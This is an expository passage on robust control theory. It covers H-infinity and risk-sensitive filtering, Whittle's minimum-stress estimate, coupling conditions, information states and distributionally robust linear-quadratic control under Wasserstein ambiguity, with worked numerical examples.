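$$\dot{\hat x} = A\hat x+Bu+\Sigma C^\top(y-C\hat x),$$

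but its matrix $\Sigma$ satisfies

$$0 = A\Sigma+\Sigma A^\top+DD^\top-\Sigma\left(C^\top C-\theta L^\top L\right)\Sigma.$$

At $\theta=0$, $L$ drops out and this becomes the Kalman filter's Riccati equation. Doyle and colleagues point out that a Kalman filter therefore estimates any linear function of the state by applying that function to the same state estimate, whereas the H-infinity filter depends on which function the designer wants to estimate.

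For $\dot x = h$, $y=x+v$ and $L=1$, the filter gain is $\Sigma=1/\sqrt{1-\theta}$. The gain is 1 for the Kalman filter ($\theta=0$) and 2.24 at $\theta=0.8$. The higher gain reduces the worst ratio of error energy to disturbance energy from 2 to 1.2, but it raises the mean squared error under white noise of unit strength from 1 to 1.34. As $\theta$ approaches 1, the gain grows without limit and the estimate approaches the latest measurement.

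### Past stress and future stress

When the controller acts on an estimate of the state, the designer has to weigh past measurements against future costs. In 1981, Whittle solved this problem for linear systems with Gaussian noise and an exponential-quadratic cost, and *The risk-sensitive certainty equivalence principle* (1986) states the result as a general principle.

Whittle works with the *stress*, which is the cost of a run minus $\gamma^2$ times a measure of how improbable its noise is. For Gaussian noise that measure is half the sum of the squared noise terms, plus a similar term for the initial state. Multiplying $e^{\theta L}$ by the probability density of the noise gives the exponential of $\theta$ times the stress, up to a constant. As *iRiSC* (2021) explains, the property of Gaussian integrals used earlier then turns each integral over an unknown quantity into a maximisation of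 the stress. What remains is an alternating sequence: minimise over the next control, maximise over the next measurement, and so on. Whittle proved that the order of these operations can change, so the designer can leave the present state until last:

1. For each possible present state $x$, find the *past stress* $S_-(x)$. This is the largest stress of any past run that ends at $x$ and agrees with the measurements and the controls already applied.
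2. For each $x$, find the *future stress* $S_+(x)$, the value of the remaining game for a designer who knows that the state is $x$.
3. Choose the state $\check x$ that maximises $S_-(x)+S_+(x)$.
4. Apply the control that would be optimal if $\check x$ were the measured state.

In the standard linear-quadratic problem the future stress is $\tfrac12x^\top Px$, with $P$ from the robust Riccati equation. The past stress is

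$$S_-(x) = -\tfrac{\gamma^2}{2}(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)+\text{constant}.$$

Setting the gradient of the sum to zero gives

$$\check x = (I-\theta\Sigma P)^{-1}\mu, \qquad u=-R^{-1}B^\top P\check x.$$

The usual name for $\check x$ is the *minimum-stress estimate*, although with the signs used here it maximises the stress. It replaces the conditional mean of LQG control. The centre $\mu$ is not the conditional mean either. It follows

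$$\dot\mu = A\mu+Bu+\Sigma C^\top(y-C\mu)+\theta\Sigma Q\mu,$$

and the last term moves it towards states that would have been more expensive to pass through. At $\theta=0$ this term vanishes and $\check x=\mu$ is the Kalman estimate.

For negative $\theta$ the designer minimises the sum in step 3 instead, and the estimate moves towards the target.

The computation still has two separate parts. *Stagewise Newton Method for Dynamic Game Control with Imperfect State Observation* (2022) compares the past stress to a Kalman filter run forwards in time and the future stress to an LQR recursion run backwards. The two stresses are combined only at the present state, in step 3.

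Hansen and Sargent find a similar division when the state is fully observed. Their decision maker first solves a control problem as if the future were known, then inserts forecasts from the worst-case model instead of the nominal one. In their example, a consumer spends according to savings and expected income. A consumer who distrusts the income model follows the same rule but forecasts lower income, and so saves more. In their calibration to postwar US data, this consumer has a discount factor of 0.9971 per period and spends the same as a more patient consumer who trusts the model and has a discount factor of 0.9995. With partial observation, the pessimism applies to the present state as well as the future.

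### Two Riccati equations and a coupling condition

For an infinite horizon, Doyle and colleagues proved exactly when a stabilising controller can keep the gain from $(h,v)$ to the penalised output below $\gamma$. Under the usual stabilisability and detectability assumptions, the stationary robust Riccati equation for $P$ and the filter equation with $Q$ in place of $L^\top L$,

$$0 = A\Sigma+\Sigma A^\top+DD^\top-\Sigma\left(C^\top C-\theta Q\right)\Sigma,$$

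must both have stabilising, nonnegative definite solutions, and these must satisfy

$$\rho(P\Sigma)<\gamma^2,$$

where the *spectral radius* $\rho$ is the largest absolute value of an eigenvalue.

If the equation for $P$ has no suitable solution, the designer could not achieve the gain $\gamma$ even with exact measurements of the state.

If the equation for $\Sigma$ has no such solution, the opponent can gain while hiding the state from the measurements. Choosing $v=-Cx$ makes $y$ zero, so a linear controller that starts at rest applies no control. For $\dot x=u+h$ and $y=x+v$ with unit weights, hiding a constant state $x$ this way incurs a penalty of $\tfrac{\gamma^2}{2}x^2$ per unit of time, while the designer's cost is $\tfrac12x^2$. If $\gamma<1$, the opponent gains for as long as the game lasts.

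The coupling condition prevents the opponent from combining the two tactics by first moving the state in secret and then exploiting it. For the same system with $\theta=0.6$, we have $\gamma^2=1.67$. By symmetry, both Riccati equations are $0=1-0.4p^2$, and each has the solution 1.58. The product of the two solutions is 2.5, which exceeds $\gamma^2$, so no controller achieves this $\gamma$.

The opponent's plan has two stages. In the first, the opponent starts from a tiny displacement and sets $v=-x$ and $h=0.63x$, so the state grows while the sensor reads zero. By the time the state reaches 1, the opponent has incurred 0.92 in penalties and the designer a running cost of 0.40, which leaves the opponent 0.53 behind. In the second stage, the opponent stops hiding the state. Even a designer who measured it exactly from then on would incur a further cost of $\tfrac12p=0.79$, net of penalties.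 The opponent ends 0.26 ahead, and taking the state to 10 instead of 1 makes the gain a hundred times as large. At $\theta=0.4$ the first stage leaves the opponent 0.97 behind and the second recovers only 0.65, so the plan loses.

In general, the opponent gives up $\tfrac{\gamma^2}{2}x^\top\Sigma^{-1}x$ in the first stage and gains $\tfrac12x^\top Px$ in the second. The opponent has a net loss for every nonzero $x$ exactly when $\gamma^2\Sigma^{-1}-P$ is positive definite, which is the coupling condition in another form. *Output-Feedback Control of the Semilinear Heat Equation via the L^2 Residue Separation* (2025) uses this form in its proof. The same matrix is the negative of the Hessian of the total stress, so the condition also guarantees that the stress has a maximum in step 3.

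The minimum-stress estimate shows the limit approaching. For this system it is $\check x=\frac{1-\theta}{1-2\theta}\,\mu$:

| $\theta$ | $\gamma^2$ | Each Riccati solution | Their product | $\check x/\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 5.00 | 1.12 | 1.25 | 1.33 |
| 0.4 | 2.50 | 1.29 | 1.67 | 3.00 |
| 0.49 | 2.04 | 1.40 | 1.96 | 25.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.67 | 1.58 | 2.50 | no maximum |

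Neither Riccati solution shows any sign of a problem near $\theta=0.5$. Above that value, the formula for $\check x$ still gives a number ($-2\mu$ at $\theta=0.6$), but this is now the state with the least stress, and the resulting control pushes the true state away from the target.

How much robustness the noisy sensor costs depends on the system. For $\dot x=ax+u+h$ with unit weights, the coupling condition fails at $\gamma=a+\sqrt{a^2+2}$:

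| System | Limit on $\theta$, state measured exactly | Limit on $\theta$, $y=x+v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Stable, $a=-1$ | 2 | 1.87 |
| $a=0$ | 1 | 0.50 |
| Unstable, $a=1$ | 1 | 0.13 |

In the unstable case, the smallest possible $\gamma$ rises from 1 with exact measurements to 2.73 when the state is only partly observed. By the small-gain argument, the designer can then guarantee stability only for model errors with gain below 0.37, rather than below 1. The opponent has more options under partial observation because the errors can then affect the sensor too.

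Doyle and colleagues expect the coupling condition usually to fail first as the designer lowers $\gamma$. Both $P$ and $\Sigma$ grow as $\gamma$ falls, and if either diverges, the product normally reaches $\gamma^2$ first. *H^∞-control for a class of boundary controlled hyperbolic PDEs* (2025) gives an exception in which the product of the two solutions is the zero matrix, so only the Riccati equations limit $\gamma$.

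When all three conditions hold, one can write the controller directly in terms of $\check x$:

$$\dot{\check x} = A\check x+Bu+D\check h+(I-\theta\Sigma P)^{-1}\Sigma C^\top(y-C\check x), \qquad \check h=\theta D^\top P\check x.$$

This filter is designed on the assumption that the worst disturbance is acting, and it responds more strongly to measurements. Its measurement gain in the example at $\theta=0.4$ is 3.87, compared with 1 for the Kalman filter. Doyle and colleagues describe it as an estimator of the control that the designer would apply with full information when that disturbance is present.

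On a finite horizon the conditions must hold at every time, and large initial uncertainty about the state can violate the coupling condition at the start. In *A Formula for the Optimal Cost in the General Discrete-Time LEQG Problem*, Shaiju and Petersen derive the discrete-time controller, which has the same form $u=-K(I-\theta\Sigma P)^{-1}\mu$. They list a positivity condition for each integral over a state or a measurement, because any of these integrals can diverge.

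### The information state

For nonlinear systems the past stress has no fixed shape, and it is unclear what the controller needs to remember. James, Baras and Elliott (1994), in *Risk-Sensitive Control and Dynamic Games for Partially Observed Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems*, answered this for the exponential criterion. Let $x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k)+w_k$ and $y_{k+1}=c(x_k)+v_k$, with Gaussian noise. Their *information state* is a function $\alpha_k(x)$ over all possible present states, and it obeys

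$$\alpha_{k+1}(x') = \int \alpha_k(x)\,e^{\theta\ell(x,u_k)}\,p(x'|x,u_k)\,q(y_{k+1}|x)\,dx,$$

where $p$ is the transition density and $q$ is the likelihood of the new measurement relative to pure noise. Without the exponential factor, this is the ordinary recursion for the conditional density of the state, apart from normalisation.

The factor is necessary because the measurements do not fully determine the cost incurred so far. Suppose they leave two states equally likely, but the path to the first would have cost 5 and the path to the second nothing. In an ordinary problem, past and future costs add, so the past cost does not affect the choice of action. An exponential problem multiplies their exponentials, so at $\theta=0.5$ the exponential of future cost counts $e^{2.5}\approx12$ times as much in the first state as in the second. The information state therefore gives the first state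 92 per cent of the weight, although its probability is 50 per cent.

The total criterion is the average of $\int\alpha_T(x)e^{\theta g(x)}dx$ over the measurements. Since the controller can compute $\alpha_k$ from data it has, the problem becomes one with a fully observed state, and dynamic programming applies:

$$V_k(\alpha) = \min_u E\left[V_{k+1}(\alpha_{k+1})\mid\alpha_k=\alpha,\;u_k=u\right].$$

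The drawback is that $V$ is now a function of a function. Even if $x$ is a single number and the computer stores $\alpha$ at only 100 points, $V$ has 100 arguments, and a grid with ten values for each would need $10^{100}$ nodes. James and colleagues say that this difficulty is inherent and that practical schemes will have to be suboptimal. Their proofs also assume bounded dynamics and costs, which excludes the linear-quadratic problem.

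Collings, James and Moore (1996), in *An Information-State Approach to Risk-Sensitive Tracking Problems*, work out the linear-quadratic case separately. If $\alpha_k$ is the exponential of a quadratic function, it keeps that form when multiplied by $e^{\theta\ell}$ and by Gaussian densities, and when integrated over $x$, provided the integral converges. The information state is therefore a Gaussian curve with a centre $\mu$, a covariance $\Sigma$ and a height. The covariance does not depend on the measurements, so the designer can compute it in advance. The height multiplies the value of every action equally, so it does not affect which action is chosen. For a system with ten state variables, the controller updates only the ten entries of $\mu$. Collings and colleagues obtain Whittle's control law this way, without using his certainty equivalence principle.

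Even when the information state is finite-dimensional, the control problem cannot always be solved exactly by a finite computation. Collings and colleagues also treat a system that jumps between $n$ discrete states, where the information state $\alpha$ is a list of $n$ numbers. The value function is defined on a continuum of such lists and has no quadratic form, so they divide the continuum into cells and solve the problem approximately.

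### When certainty equivalence fails

As the noise becomes small and risk sensitivity rises to match, the integral in the recursion for $\alpha$ turns into a maximum, as it did for the fully observed problem. James and colleagues show that the logarithm of $\alpha$, suitably scaled, then converges to the past stress $S_-$, and that the control problem converges to a deterministic game with partial observation. If $W(S_-)$ is the upper value of that game, then

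$$W(S_-) \;\ge\; \max_x\left\{S_-(x)+S_+(x)\right\},$$

because a designer who learns the state can do no worse than one who does not. They prove that Whittle's recipe is optimal for the game if equality holds at every time and for every possible past stress. The designer then needs only $S_+$, a function of $x$, instead of $W$, a function of functions.

Equality can fail, and James and colleagues cite a 1992 counterexample by Bo Bernhardsson. To see why in a one-step problem, suppose the state is either $-1$ or $1$, with equal past stress of zero, and the cost is $\tfrac12(x+u)^2$. A designer who knew the state would choose $u=-x$ and get zero cost, so the right side of the inequality is zero. Without that knowledge, the best control is $u=0$, which gives a cost of $\tfrac12$ in either case. Whittle's recipe is to pick one of the two states and act as if it were certain, which gives a cost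 of 2 if the state is the other one. A small difference in past stress would determine which state is picked but would hardly reduce this risk.

The coupling condition excludes such cases in the linear-quadratic problem because it ensures that the total stress has a single peak. Methods that repeatedly make linear-quadratic approximations around one path, such as *iRiSC*, also produce a total stress with a single peak. They can work well when the measurements narrow the state to one region, but they cannot represent two separate possibilities that require opposite actions.

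## Uncertainty about the distribution of the noise

A designer can estimate the distribution of a system's noise from a few dozen recordings, but the estimate will be partly wrong, and the noise may change later. *Distributionally robust control* lets the opponent choose any distribution in an *ambiguity set*, which usually contains all distributions within some distance of a nominal one. The designer minimises the expected cost under the worst distribution in the set.

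Relative entropy is one possible distance, but it fits recorded data badly. The *empirical distribution* of $N$ samples gives each recorded value the probability $1/N$ and every other value zero. An opponent with finite relative entropy could then change how often the recorded values occur, but could never produce a new one. The *2-Wasserstein distance* $W_2$ instead measures how far one has to move the probability:

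$$W_2(\mu,\nu)^2 = \min E\,|w-\hat w|^2,$$

where the minimum runs over all ways of pairing a variable $w$ with distribution $\mu$ and a variable $\hat w$ with distribution $\nu$. For example, adding 0.1 to every sample gives a distribution at distance 0.1. Between two Gaussians on a line, the squared distance is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations.

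### Zero-mean noise leaves the gain unchanged

Let $x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+Dw_t$, and suppose the controller observes the state. At each step the opponent chooses the distribution of $w_t$ from a ball around the nominal distribution, but the noise must have mean zero and be uncorrelated over time. The optimal gain is then the same as for the standard regulator, regardless of the size of the ball.

To see why, let $P_t$ solve the ordinary Riccati recursion, with gain $K_t$ and $H_t=R+B^\top P_{t+1}B$. Completing the square in $u$ turns the cost of one step plus the value of the next state into

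$$\tfrac12x^\top P_tx+\tfrac12(u+K_tx)^\top H_t(u+K_tx)+(Ax+Bu)^\top P_{t+1}Dw+\tfrac12w^\top D^\top P_{t+1}Dw.$$

With $u=-K_tx$ the second term vanishes. The state is then a linear function of earlier noise, which is uncorrelated with $w$, so the third term averages to zero. The last term adds $\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}(D^\top P_{t+1}D\Sigma_t)$, where $\Sigma_t$ is the covariance of the noise. The opponent can raise this amount, but it is the same at every state. No other control rule has a lower worst-case cost, because if the opponent makes the noise independent over time with the worst covariances, the third term averages to zero under every rule and any departure from $-K_tx$ only adds to the cost.

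Certainty equivalence therefore extends to noise of unknown strength and shape. This result does not cover a wrong coefficient or a miscalibrated actuator, whose effects are correlated with earlier noise.

### An opponent who reacts to the state

The robust Riccati equation appears again when the opponent may choose a new distribution, with any mean, after seeing the state. Kim and Yang (2021), in *Distributional Robustness in Minimax Linear Quadratic Control with Wasserstein Distance*, study this game with a soft penalty. In the scaling used here, the opponent incurs a penalty of $\tfrac{\gamma^2}{2}W_2(\mu,\nu)^2$ at each step for replacing the empirical distribution $\nu$ with $\mu$.

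The opponent searches over all probability distributions, but the search splits into one small problem per sample. Any new distribution comes from moving the probability of each sample $\hat w_i$ somewhere, and the opponent pays for each move separately. With $z=Ax+Bu$ for the predicted next state,

$$\max_\mu\left\{E^\mu V(z+Dw)-\tfrac{\gamma^2}{2}W_2(\mu,\nu)^2\right\}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\max_w\left\{V(z+Dw)-\tfrac{\gamma^2}{2}|w-\hat w_i|^2\right\}.$$

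Now let $V=\tfrac12x^\top P_+x$ and write $w=\hat w_i+h$. Each maximum on the right is the opponent's problem from the discrete-time game, with $z+D\hat w_i$ as the predicted state. It is finite if $\gamma^2I-D^\top P_+D$ is positive definite, and it then equals $\tfrac12(z+D\hat w_i)^\top\tilde P(z+D\hat w_i)$, with the same matrix $\tilde P$ as before. For samples with mean zero and covariance $\hat\Sigma$, the average is

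$$\tfrac12z^\top\tilde Pz+\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}\left(D^\top\tilde PD\,\hat\Sigma\right).$$

The first term leads to the robust Riccati recursion and the second is a constant, so the value function stays quadratic. If the samples have a nonzero mean, $V$ acquires a linear term and the control includes a constant offset, but $P$ and the feedback gain stay the same.

Kim and Yang omit the factors of one half and write the penalty as $\lambda W_2^2$. Halving both the cost and the penalty leaves $P$ unchanged, so $\lambda$ is $\gamma^2$, and they require $\lambda$ to exceed the largest eigenvalue of $D^\top P_tD$ at every step $t\ge1$. When the system starts at rest and the samples have mean zero, their controller is the H-infinity controller. The bound on its disturbance gain should be $\sqrt\lambda=\gamma$ rather than the $\lambda$ they give, because $\lambda$ multiplies a squared distance.

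With one state and $D=1$, the opponent multiplies every possible next state $z+\hat w_i$ by $1/(1-\theta p_+)$. When $\theta p_+=\tfrac12$, this doubles both the predicted state $z$ and the spread around it. The wider spread only adds a constant, but the shift in the noise's mean grows with the predicted state and makes the designer act more strongly. The standard gain would therefore remain optimal if the opponent could observe the state but had to keep the noise's mean at zero.

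The gain does not depend on the noise covariance, whereas under the exponential criterion it does. The difference arises because the Wasserstein penalty measures a shift of the mean in the units of the noise, not in standard deviations. A given shift therefore incurs the same penalty even if the recorded noise is zero.

Kim and Yang guarantee that $P$ converges over long horizons under the extra condition that $BR^{-1}B^\top-\theta DD^\top$ is nonnegative definite. Wu and Ji (2026), in *Mean-Covariance Turnpikes in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, make the same assumption and note that it confines the disturbance to directions the control can reach. The condition is stricter than necessary, since it fails for $x_{t+1}=\tfrac12x_t+u_t+w_t$ with $Q=\tfrac14$, $R=1$ and $\theta=1.5$, yet the recursion started from zero converges to $p=0.36$. Under their assumptions,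 Wu and Ji prove that the mean and covariance of the state stay close to constant values except near the start and end of the horizon. A designer can therefore use one fixed rule for most of the run and the exact time-varying gains only for the last steps, and the extra cost falls exponentially with the number of those steps.

Kim and Yang tested the method on a simulated New England power grid with ten generators, using ten noise samples. Under the worst-case distribution, the generators' frequencies settled in 3.1 seconds on average with the robust controller and 4.8 seconds with the standard one. This comparison favours the robust controller because they designed it against that distribution. The comparison also allowed the opponent to move the noise by 0.5, although the noise vector had a typical size of about 0.3. In a separate test of how often the guaranteed cost bound held, a radius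 of about 0.003 was sufficient.

### A hard ball at every step

If the opponent may instead choose any distribution within a distance $\rho$ at no charge, the value function loses its quadratic form, as it did under a hard bound on $h$. Take one state with value $\tfrac12p_+x^2$ at the next step, and let the noise have mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The next state then has root-mean-square size $m=\sqrt{z^2+s^2}$, and the opponent can increase this size by at most $\rho$, which it does by stretching every outcome in proportion. The result is

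$$\tfrac12p_+\left(\sqrt{z^2+s^2}+\rho\right)^2=\tfrac12p_+\left(z^2+s^2+\rho^2\right)+p_+\rho\sqrt{z^2+s^2}.$$

The square root in the last term behaves like $|z|$ far from the target, so it is not quadratic in $z$. The noise smooths the corner that $|z|$ has at $z=0$.

In the earlier one-step problem, where an object moves from $x$ to $x-u+w$, the designer acts as if facing a soft penalty with $\theta=\rho/(\rho+m)$. For $\rho=s=1$, the ratio $u/x$ is 0.67 near the target and 0.59 at $x=5$, and it approaches the nominal 0.5 far away. In *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity*, Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues (2026) use the same structure for general systems with bounded states and actions. They compute the worst case at each step by optimising a single multiplier that depends on the state and the action.

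As with the hard bound on $h$, the soft-penalty game gives an upper bound, and *Minimax control of ambiguous linear stochastic systems using the Wasserstein metric* (2020) describes it as a Lagrangian relaxation of the problem with the hard ball. Over $T$ steps, the expected cost of the soft-penalty controller under any distribution in the balls is at most

$$V(x(0))+\tfrac{\gamma^2}{2}\rho^2T.$$

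Kim and Yang prove that this bound is convex in $\gamma^2$, so the best $\gamma$ is easy to find.

### Linear rules for noisy measurements

When the controller receives only $y=Cx+v$, the opponent's choice matters even if the noise has mean zero, because the Kalman filter depends on how strong the process noise is relative to the sensor noise. Taşkesen, Iancu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control*, show which controller is optimal under these assumptions:

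- the nominal noise is Gaussian with mean zero;
- the initial state and each noise term have their own ambiguity set, and the average product of any two different terms is zero;
- among all distributions with a given mean and covariance, a Gaussian is closest to the nominal one;
- the means and second moments that the opponent can choose form a closed, bounded and convex set.

The 2-Wasserstein distance and relative entropy both satisfy the conditions on distance. In *Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (2023), Taşkesen and colleagues had proved the result for the Wasserstein distance with zero-mean noise.

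The proof bounds the value of the game from above and below. It first removes the effect of the control from the measurements. The controller runs a noise-free copy of the model with the same inputs and subtracts the copy's output from $y$. The difference, called the *purified observation*, depends only on the noise, and any rule based on the measurements can be rewritten in terms of purified observations.

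For the upper bound, the designer may use only affine rules, which are linear functions of the observations plus a constant. The opponent may use any distribution whose mean and covariance match those of some Gaussian in the ambiguity set. These changes restrict the designer and give the opponent more options, so they can only raise the value of the game. Under an affine rule, the expected cost depends only on the mean and second moments of the noise, so each player needs to choose only finitely many numbers.

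For the lower bound, the opponent moves first and may choose only Gaussians. The best reply to a known Gaussian is affine, so the players have the same options as before but choose in the opposite order. The cost is convex in the designer's parameters and linear in the opponent's, so by Sion's minimax theorem the order does not matter. The two bounds are therefore equal, and no nonlinear rule can improve on the best affine one.

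Under mild further conditions, which both distances satisfy, the optimal rule is linear and the opponent has a best strategy with mean zero. A constant bias would not help the opponent, because the designer could cancel it with a constant offset. The opponent instead increases the noise by choosing covariances at least as large as the nominal ones in every direction.

Since the worst case is a fixed Gaussian distribution, the controller is an LQG controller designed for that distribution. Its feedback gain is the standard one, and only the filter changes. Suppose the state is a random walk plus the control, the process noise has standard deviation 0.1, the sensor noise has standard deviation 1, and each noise distribution may be off by a Wasserstein distance of 0.1. The worst-case standard deviations are then 0.2 and 1.1. In the long run, the nominal filter corrects its estimate by 9.5 per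 cent of the difference between measurement and prediction, and the robust filter by 16.6 per cent.

Taşkesen and colleagues draw from this result the rule of thumb that one should inflate the noise covariance when in doubt. But multiplying every covariance by the same factor would not change the Kalman gain, which depends only on their ratios. Inflating only the process noise can also make the controller less robust to errors in the dynamics, as it did in Doyle's example.

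With several noise components, the opponent must choose how to divide its budget among directions. Taşkesen and colleagues compute this division with a *Frank-Wolfe algorithm*. Each iteration solves an ordinary LQG problem for the current covariances, calculates how fast the optimal cost would rise with each covariance, and moves the covariances part of the way towards the most harmful permitted ones. The search for these most harmful covariances splits into a separate problem for each noise term, and a computer can solve these problems in parallel. For both distances, each problem reduces to an equation in one unknown.

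On random problems with ten states, the algorithm was faster than the commercial solver MOSEK at every horizon, and some MOSEK runs took more than 100 seconds. For a horizon of ten steps, 50 iterations gave a highly accurate solution. In a smaller test with two states and two steps, the robust controller had a much lower worst-case cost than the nominal one, and almost the same cost when the nominal distribution was correct. That test was easy because the state shrank by about 90 per cent at each step even without control. A poor estimate would do more harm in a system that is unstable or slow to settle.

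### Noise that is correlated over time

Disturbances such as wind or electricity demand often persist from one step to the next. Nylöf, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimality of Affine Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, let the opponent introduce such correlations by placing a single Wasserstein ball around the nominal distribution of the whole noise sequence. They prove that an affine rule is still optimal if the nominal distribution is Gaussian or, more generally, *elliptical*. The worst-case distribution is the nominal one after a linear transformation and a shift.

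Past noise now helps to predict future noise, so an estimate of the present state no longer contains everything the controller needs, and the filter and feedback can no longer be designed separately. The proof uses the same two bounds, but must find the best response to a known distribution without that separation. Even a controller that observes the state may have to remember earlier noise to cancel the part that persists.

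A ball around the distribution of the whole noise sequence also covers some errors in the dynamics. Suppose the true system contains an additional disturbance $h_t=kx_t$. Under a given controller, the true system behaves like the nominal system with noise $w_t+h_t$, and the distribution of this noise sequence lies within $\sqrt{E\sum_t|h_t|^2}$ of the distribution of $w$. The guarantee therefore covers every such error whose expected total energy $E\sum_t|h_t|^2$ is at most $\rho^2$. If an error destabilises the loop, its expected total energy exceeds any fixed $\rho^2$ when the horizon is long enough.

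Nylöf and colleagues compared their controller with the standard LQG controller and the one by Taşkesen and colleagues. They simulated a ring-shaped power network with 20 nodes, 40 states and noisy frequency measurements at every second node. They added a randomly generated correlated part, multiplied by an intensity $\kappa$, to the nominal covariance. Above $\kappa=0.15$ their controller had the lowest cost of the three, and below that its cost was only slightly higher than the others'.

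The added part also increased the variance of every noise component, so the test does not isolate the effect of correlation. The horizon was only two steps, which left little time for persistent noise to accumulate.

### A linear rule without a quadratic value function

The value function need not be quadratic even when affine rules are optimal, and neither of these proofs uses dynamic programming. In the one-step problem with a hard ball, the object starts at a known position $x$, and the controller observes nothing before it acts. The best control is therefore a single number, which is trivially an affine rule, but it is not proportional to $x$, and the optimal cost is not quadratic in $x$. The theorem of Nylöf and colleagues likewise fixes the nominal distribution, including the average starting position, and a different starting position can require different coefficients.

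| What the opponent may choose | Best controller | Optimal cost as a function of the starting state |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-mean, uncorrelated noise; state observed | standard gain | quadratic |
| Zero-mean, uncorrelated noise; noisy measurements | standard gain with a different filter | quadratic in the starting estimate |
| Correlated noise within one ball | affine rule with memory | generally not quadratic |
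| A new distribution at every state, with a soft penalty | gain from the robust Riccati equation | quadratic |
| A new distribution at every state, within a hard ball | nonlinear feedback | not quadratic |

In the second row, the cost is quadratic because zero-mean, uncorrelated noise adds the same amount wherever the system starts. This matters when a designer wants to restart the calculation halfway through a run, because with a quadratic value function, one matrix gives the best control for every state the system might have reached. An affine rule for a whole run is the best plan made at the start, but it may not be the best against an opponent who gets a fresh budget halfway through.

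### What the protection costs

A designer who knew the true distribution of the noise could compute the best controller for it, called the *oracle*. The price of robustness is how much higher the robust controller's cost is than the oracle's under the true distribution. *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control* (Martin and Belgioioso, 2026) bounds this price for a finite horizon, linear control rules and zero-mean noise. The ambiguity set is a ball around the empirical distribution of $N$ recorded noise sequences.

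Under a linear rule, the expected cost depends on the noise only through its covariance. Let $\beta^2$ be the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance and $\alpha$ the smallest eigenvalue of the true covariance. Every distribution in the ball has a covariance within $\rho(2\beta+\rho)$ of the sample covariance. If the ball contains the true distribution, all of them lie within twice that amount of the true covariance. The robust controller's true cost is at most its worst-case cost, which is at most the oracle's worst-case cost, and so

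$$\text{robust cost}\;\le\;\text{oracle cost}\times\left(1+\frac{2\rho(2\beta+\rho)}{\alpha}\right).$$

The bound on the excess grows nearly in proportion to the radius $\rho$ when $\rho$ is small, and with its square when $\rho$ is large. With $\alpha=\beta=1$, the bound is 4 per cent at $\rho=0.01$, 42 per cent at $\rho=0.1$ and 600 per cent at $\rho=1$. It is worse if the noise is weak in some direction, because the same distance is then a larger relative change.

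The number of samples needed to ensure that the ball contains the true distribution grows like $\rho^{-d}$, where $d$ is the number of components in the whole noise sequence. The number needed to keep the excess below a small fraction $\varepsilon$ grows like $\varepsilon^{-d}$. In the paper's simulation, which has two states and five time steps, halving $\varepsilon$ would multiply this second number by more than 16,000.

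The simulated system has a position and a velocity, and the controller receives only a noisy measurement of the position. Martin and Belgioioso varied the number of samples from 50 to 50,000 and the radius from 0.0001 to 2. With 50 or 100 samples, a small positive radius lowered the true cost, because a controller fitted closely to a small sample also fits the random variation in that sample. With larger samples, any increase in the radius raised the cost. At large radii the cost was about the same for every sample size, so extra data no longer helped.

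The bound held in these simulations even though they did not meet the theorem's conditions, which require noise with thinner tails than Gaussian noise and far more than 50,000 samples. The bound often held even when the true distribution lay outside the ball. One likely reason is that the ball has to contain the entire distribution, while the cost depends only on the covariance, which a designer can estimate from far fewer samples.

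## Choosing how much model error to guard against, and what it costs

The Riccati equation gives a different robust controller for every $\theta$ below the breakdown value, so the designer still has to choose $\theta$. A controller with a larger $\theta$ performs worse when the nominal model is right and usually better when that model is badly wrong.

### The cost of one unnecessary precaution

Take the scalar system $\dot x = ax+u+h$ with unit weights and nominal coefficient $a=1$. The standard regulator is $u=-2.41x$, and the robust controller for $\theta=0.5$ is $u=-4.45x$. Starting from $x=1$ without noise, the control $u=-Kx$ costs

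$$\frac{1+K^2}{4(K-a)}$$

when $a$ is the true coefficient and $K>a$.

| True $a$ | Standard, $u=-2.41x$ | Robust, $u=-4.45x$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 1.17 |
| 1 | 1.21 | 1.51 |
| 1.42 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| 2 | 4.12 | 2.12 |
| 3 | infinite | 3.59 |

The robust controller's cost is 25 per cent higher than the standard controller's if the model is right ($a=1$), but about half as large if the true coefficient is 2. The two costs are equal near $a=1.42$, and below that the standard controller does better. A designer who considers only $a=1$ and $a=2$ possible should prefer the robust controller once the probability of $a=2$ exceeds about 13 per cent.

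The table below shows the trade-offs for a wider range of $\theta$. Its last column gives the longest delay in the control signal that each loop can tolerate when $a=1$.

| $\theta$ | $\gamma$ | Gain $K$ | Cost if $a=1$ | Cost if $a=2$ | Tolerated delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 2.41 | 1.21 | 4.12 | 0.52 |
| 0.25 | 2.00 | 3.10 | 1.26 | 2.41 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 4.45 | 1.51 | 2.12 | 0.31 |
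| 0.75 | 1.15 | 8.47 | 2.43 | 2.81 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 20.5 | 5.40 | 5.69 | 0.07 |

The first increase in $\theta$, from $0$ to $0.25$, raises the nominal cost by less than 5 per cent and lowers the cost at $a=2$ by 41 per cent. The standard regulator minimises the nominal cost, so a small change in gain raises that cost only in proportion to the square of the change, while the cost at $a=2$ falls in proportion to the change itself.

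### The smallest feasible gamma

One way to avoid choosing $\theta$ is to maximize robustness. In the example, the bisection search for the smallest feasible $\gamma$ approaches $\gamma=1$.

Designers usually stop well short of the limit because performance deteriorates as they approach it. In the table, raising $\theta$ from 0.5 to 0.9 more than triples the nominal cost, increases even the cost at $a=2$ from 2.12 to 5.69, and cuts the tolerated delay by three quarters. The gain bound does not cover delays, because for fast commands the difference between $u$ and its delayed copy can be twice as large as $u$. Minimising $\gamma$ therefore protects against the errors the designer has modelled but can make the loop more sensitive to others. In a stable system, the problem at the limit is that the decay rate goes to zero, as the analysis of breakdown showed.

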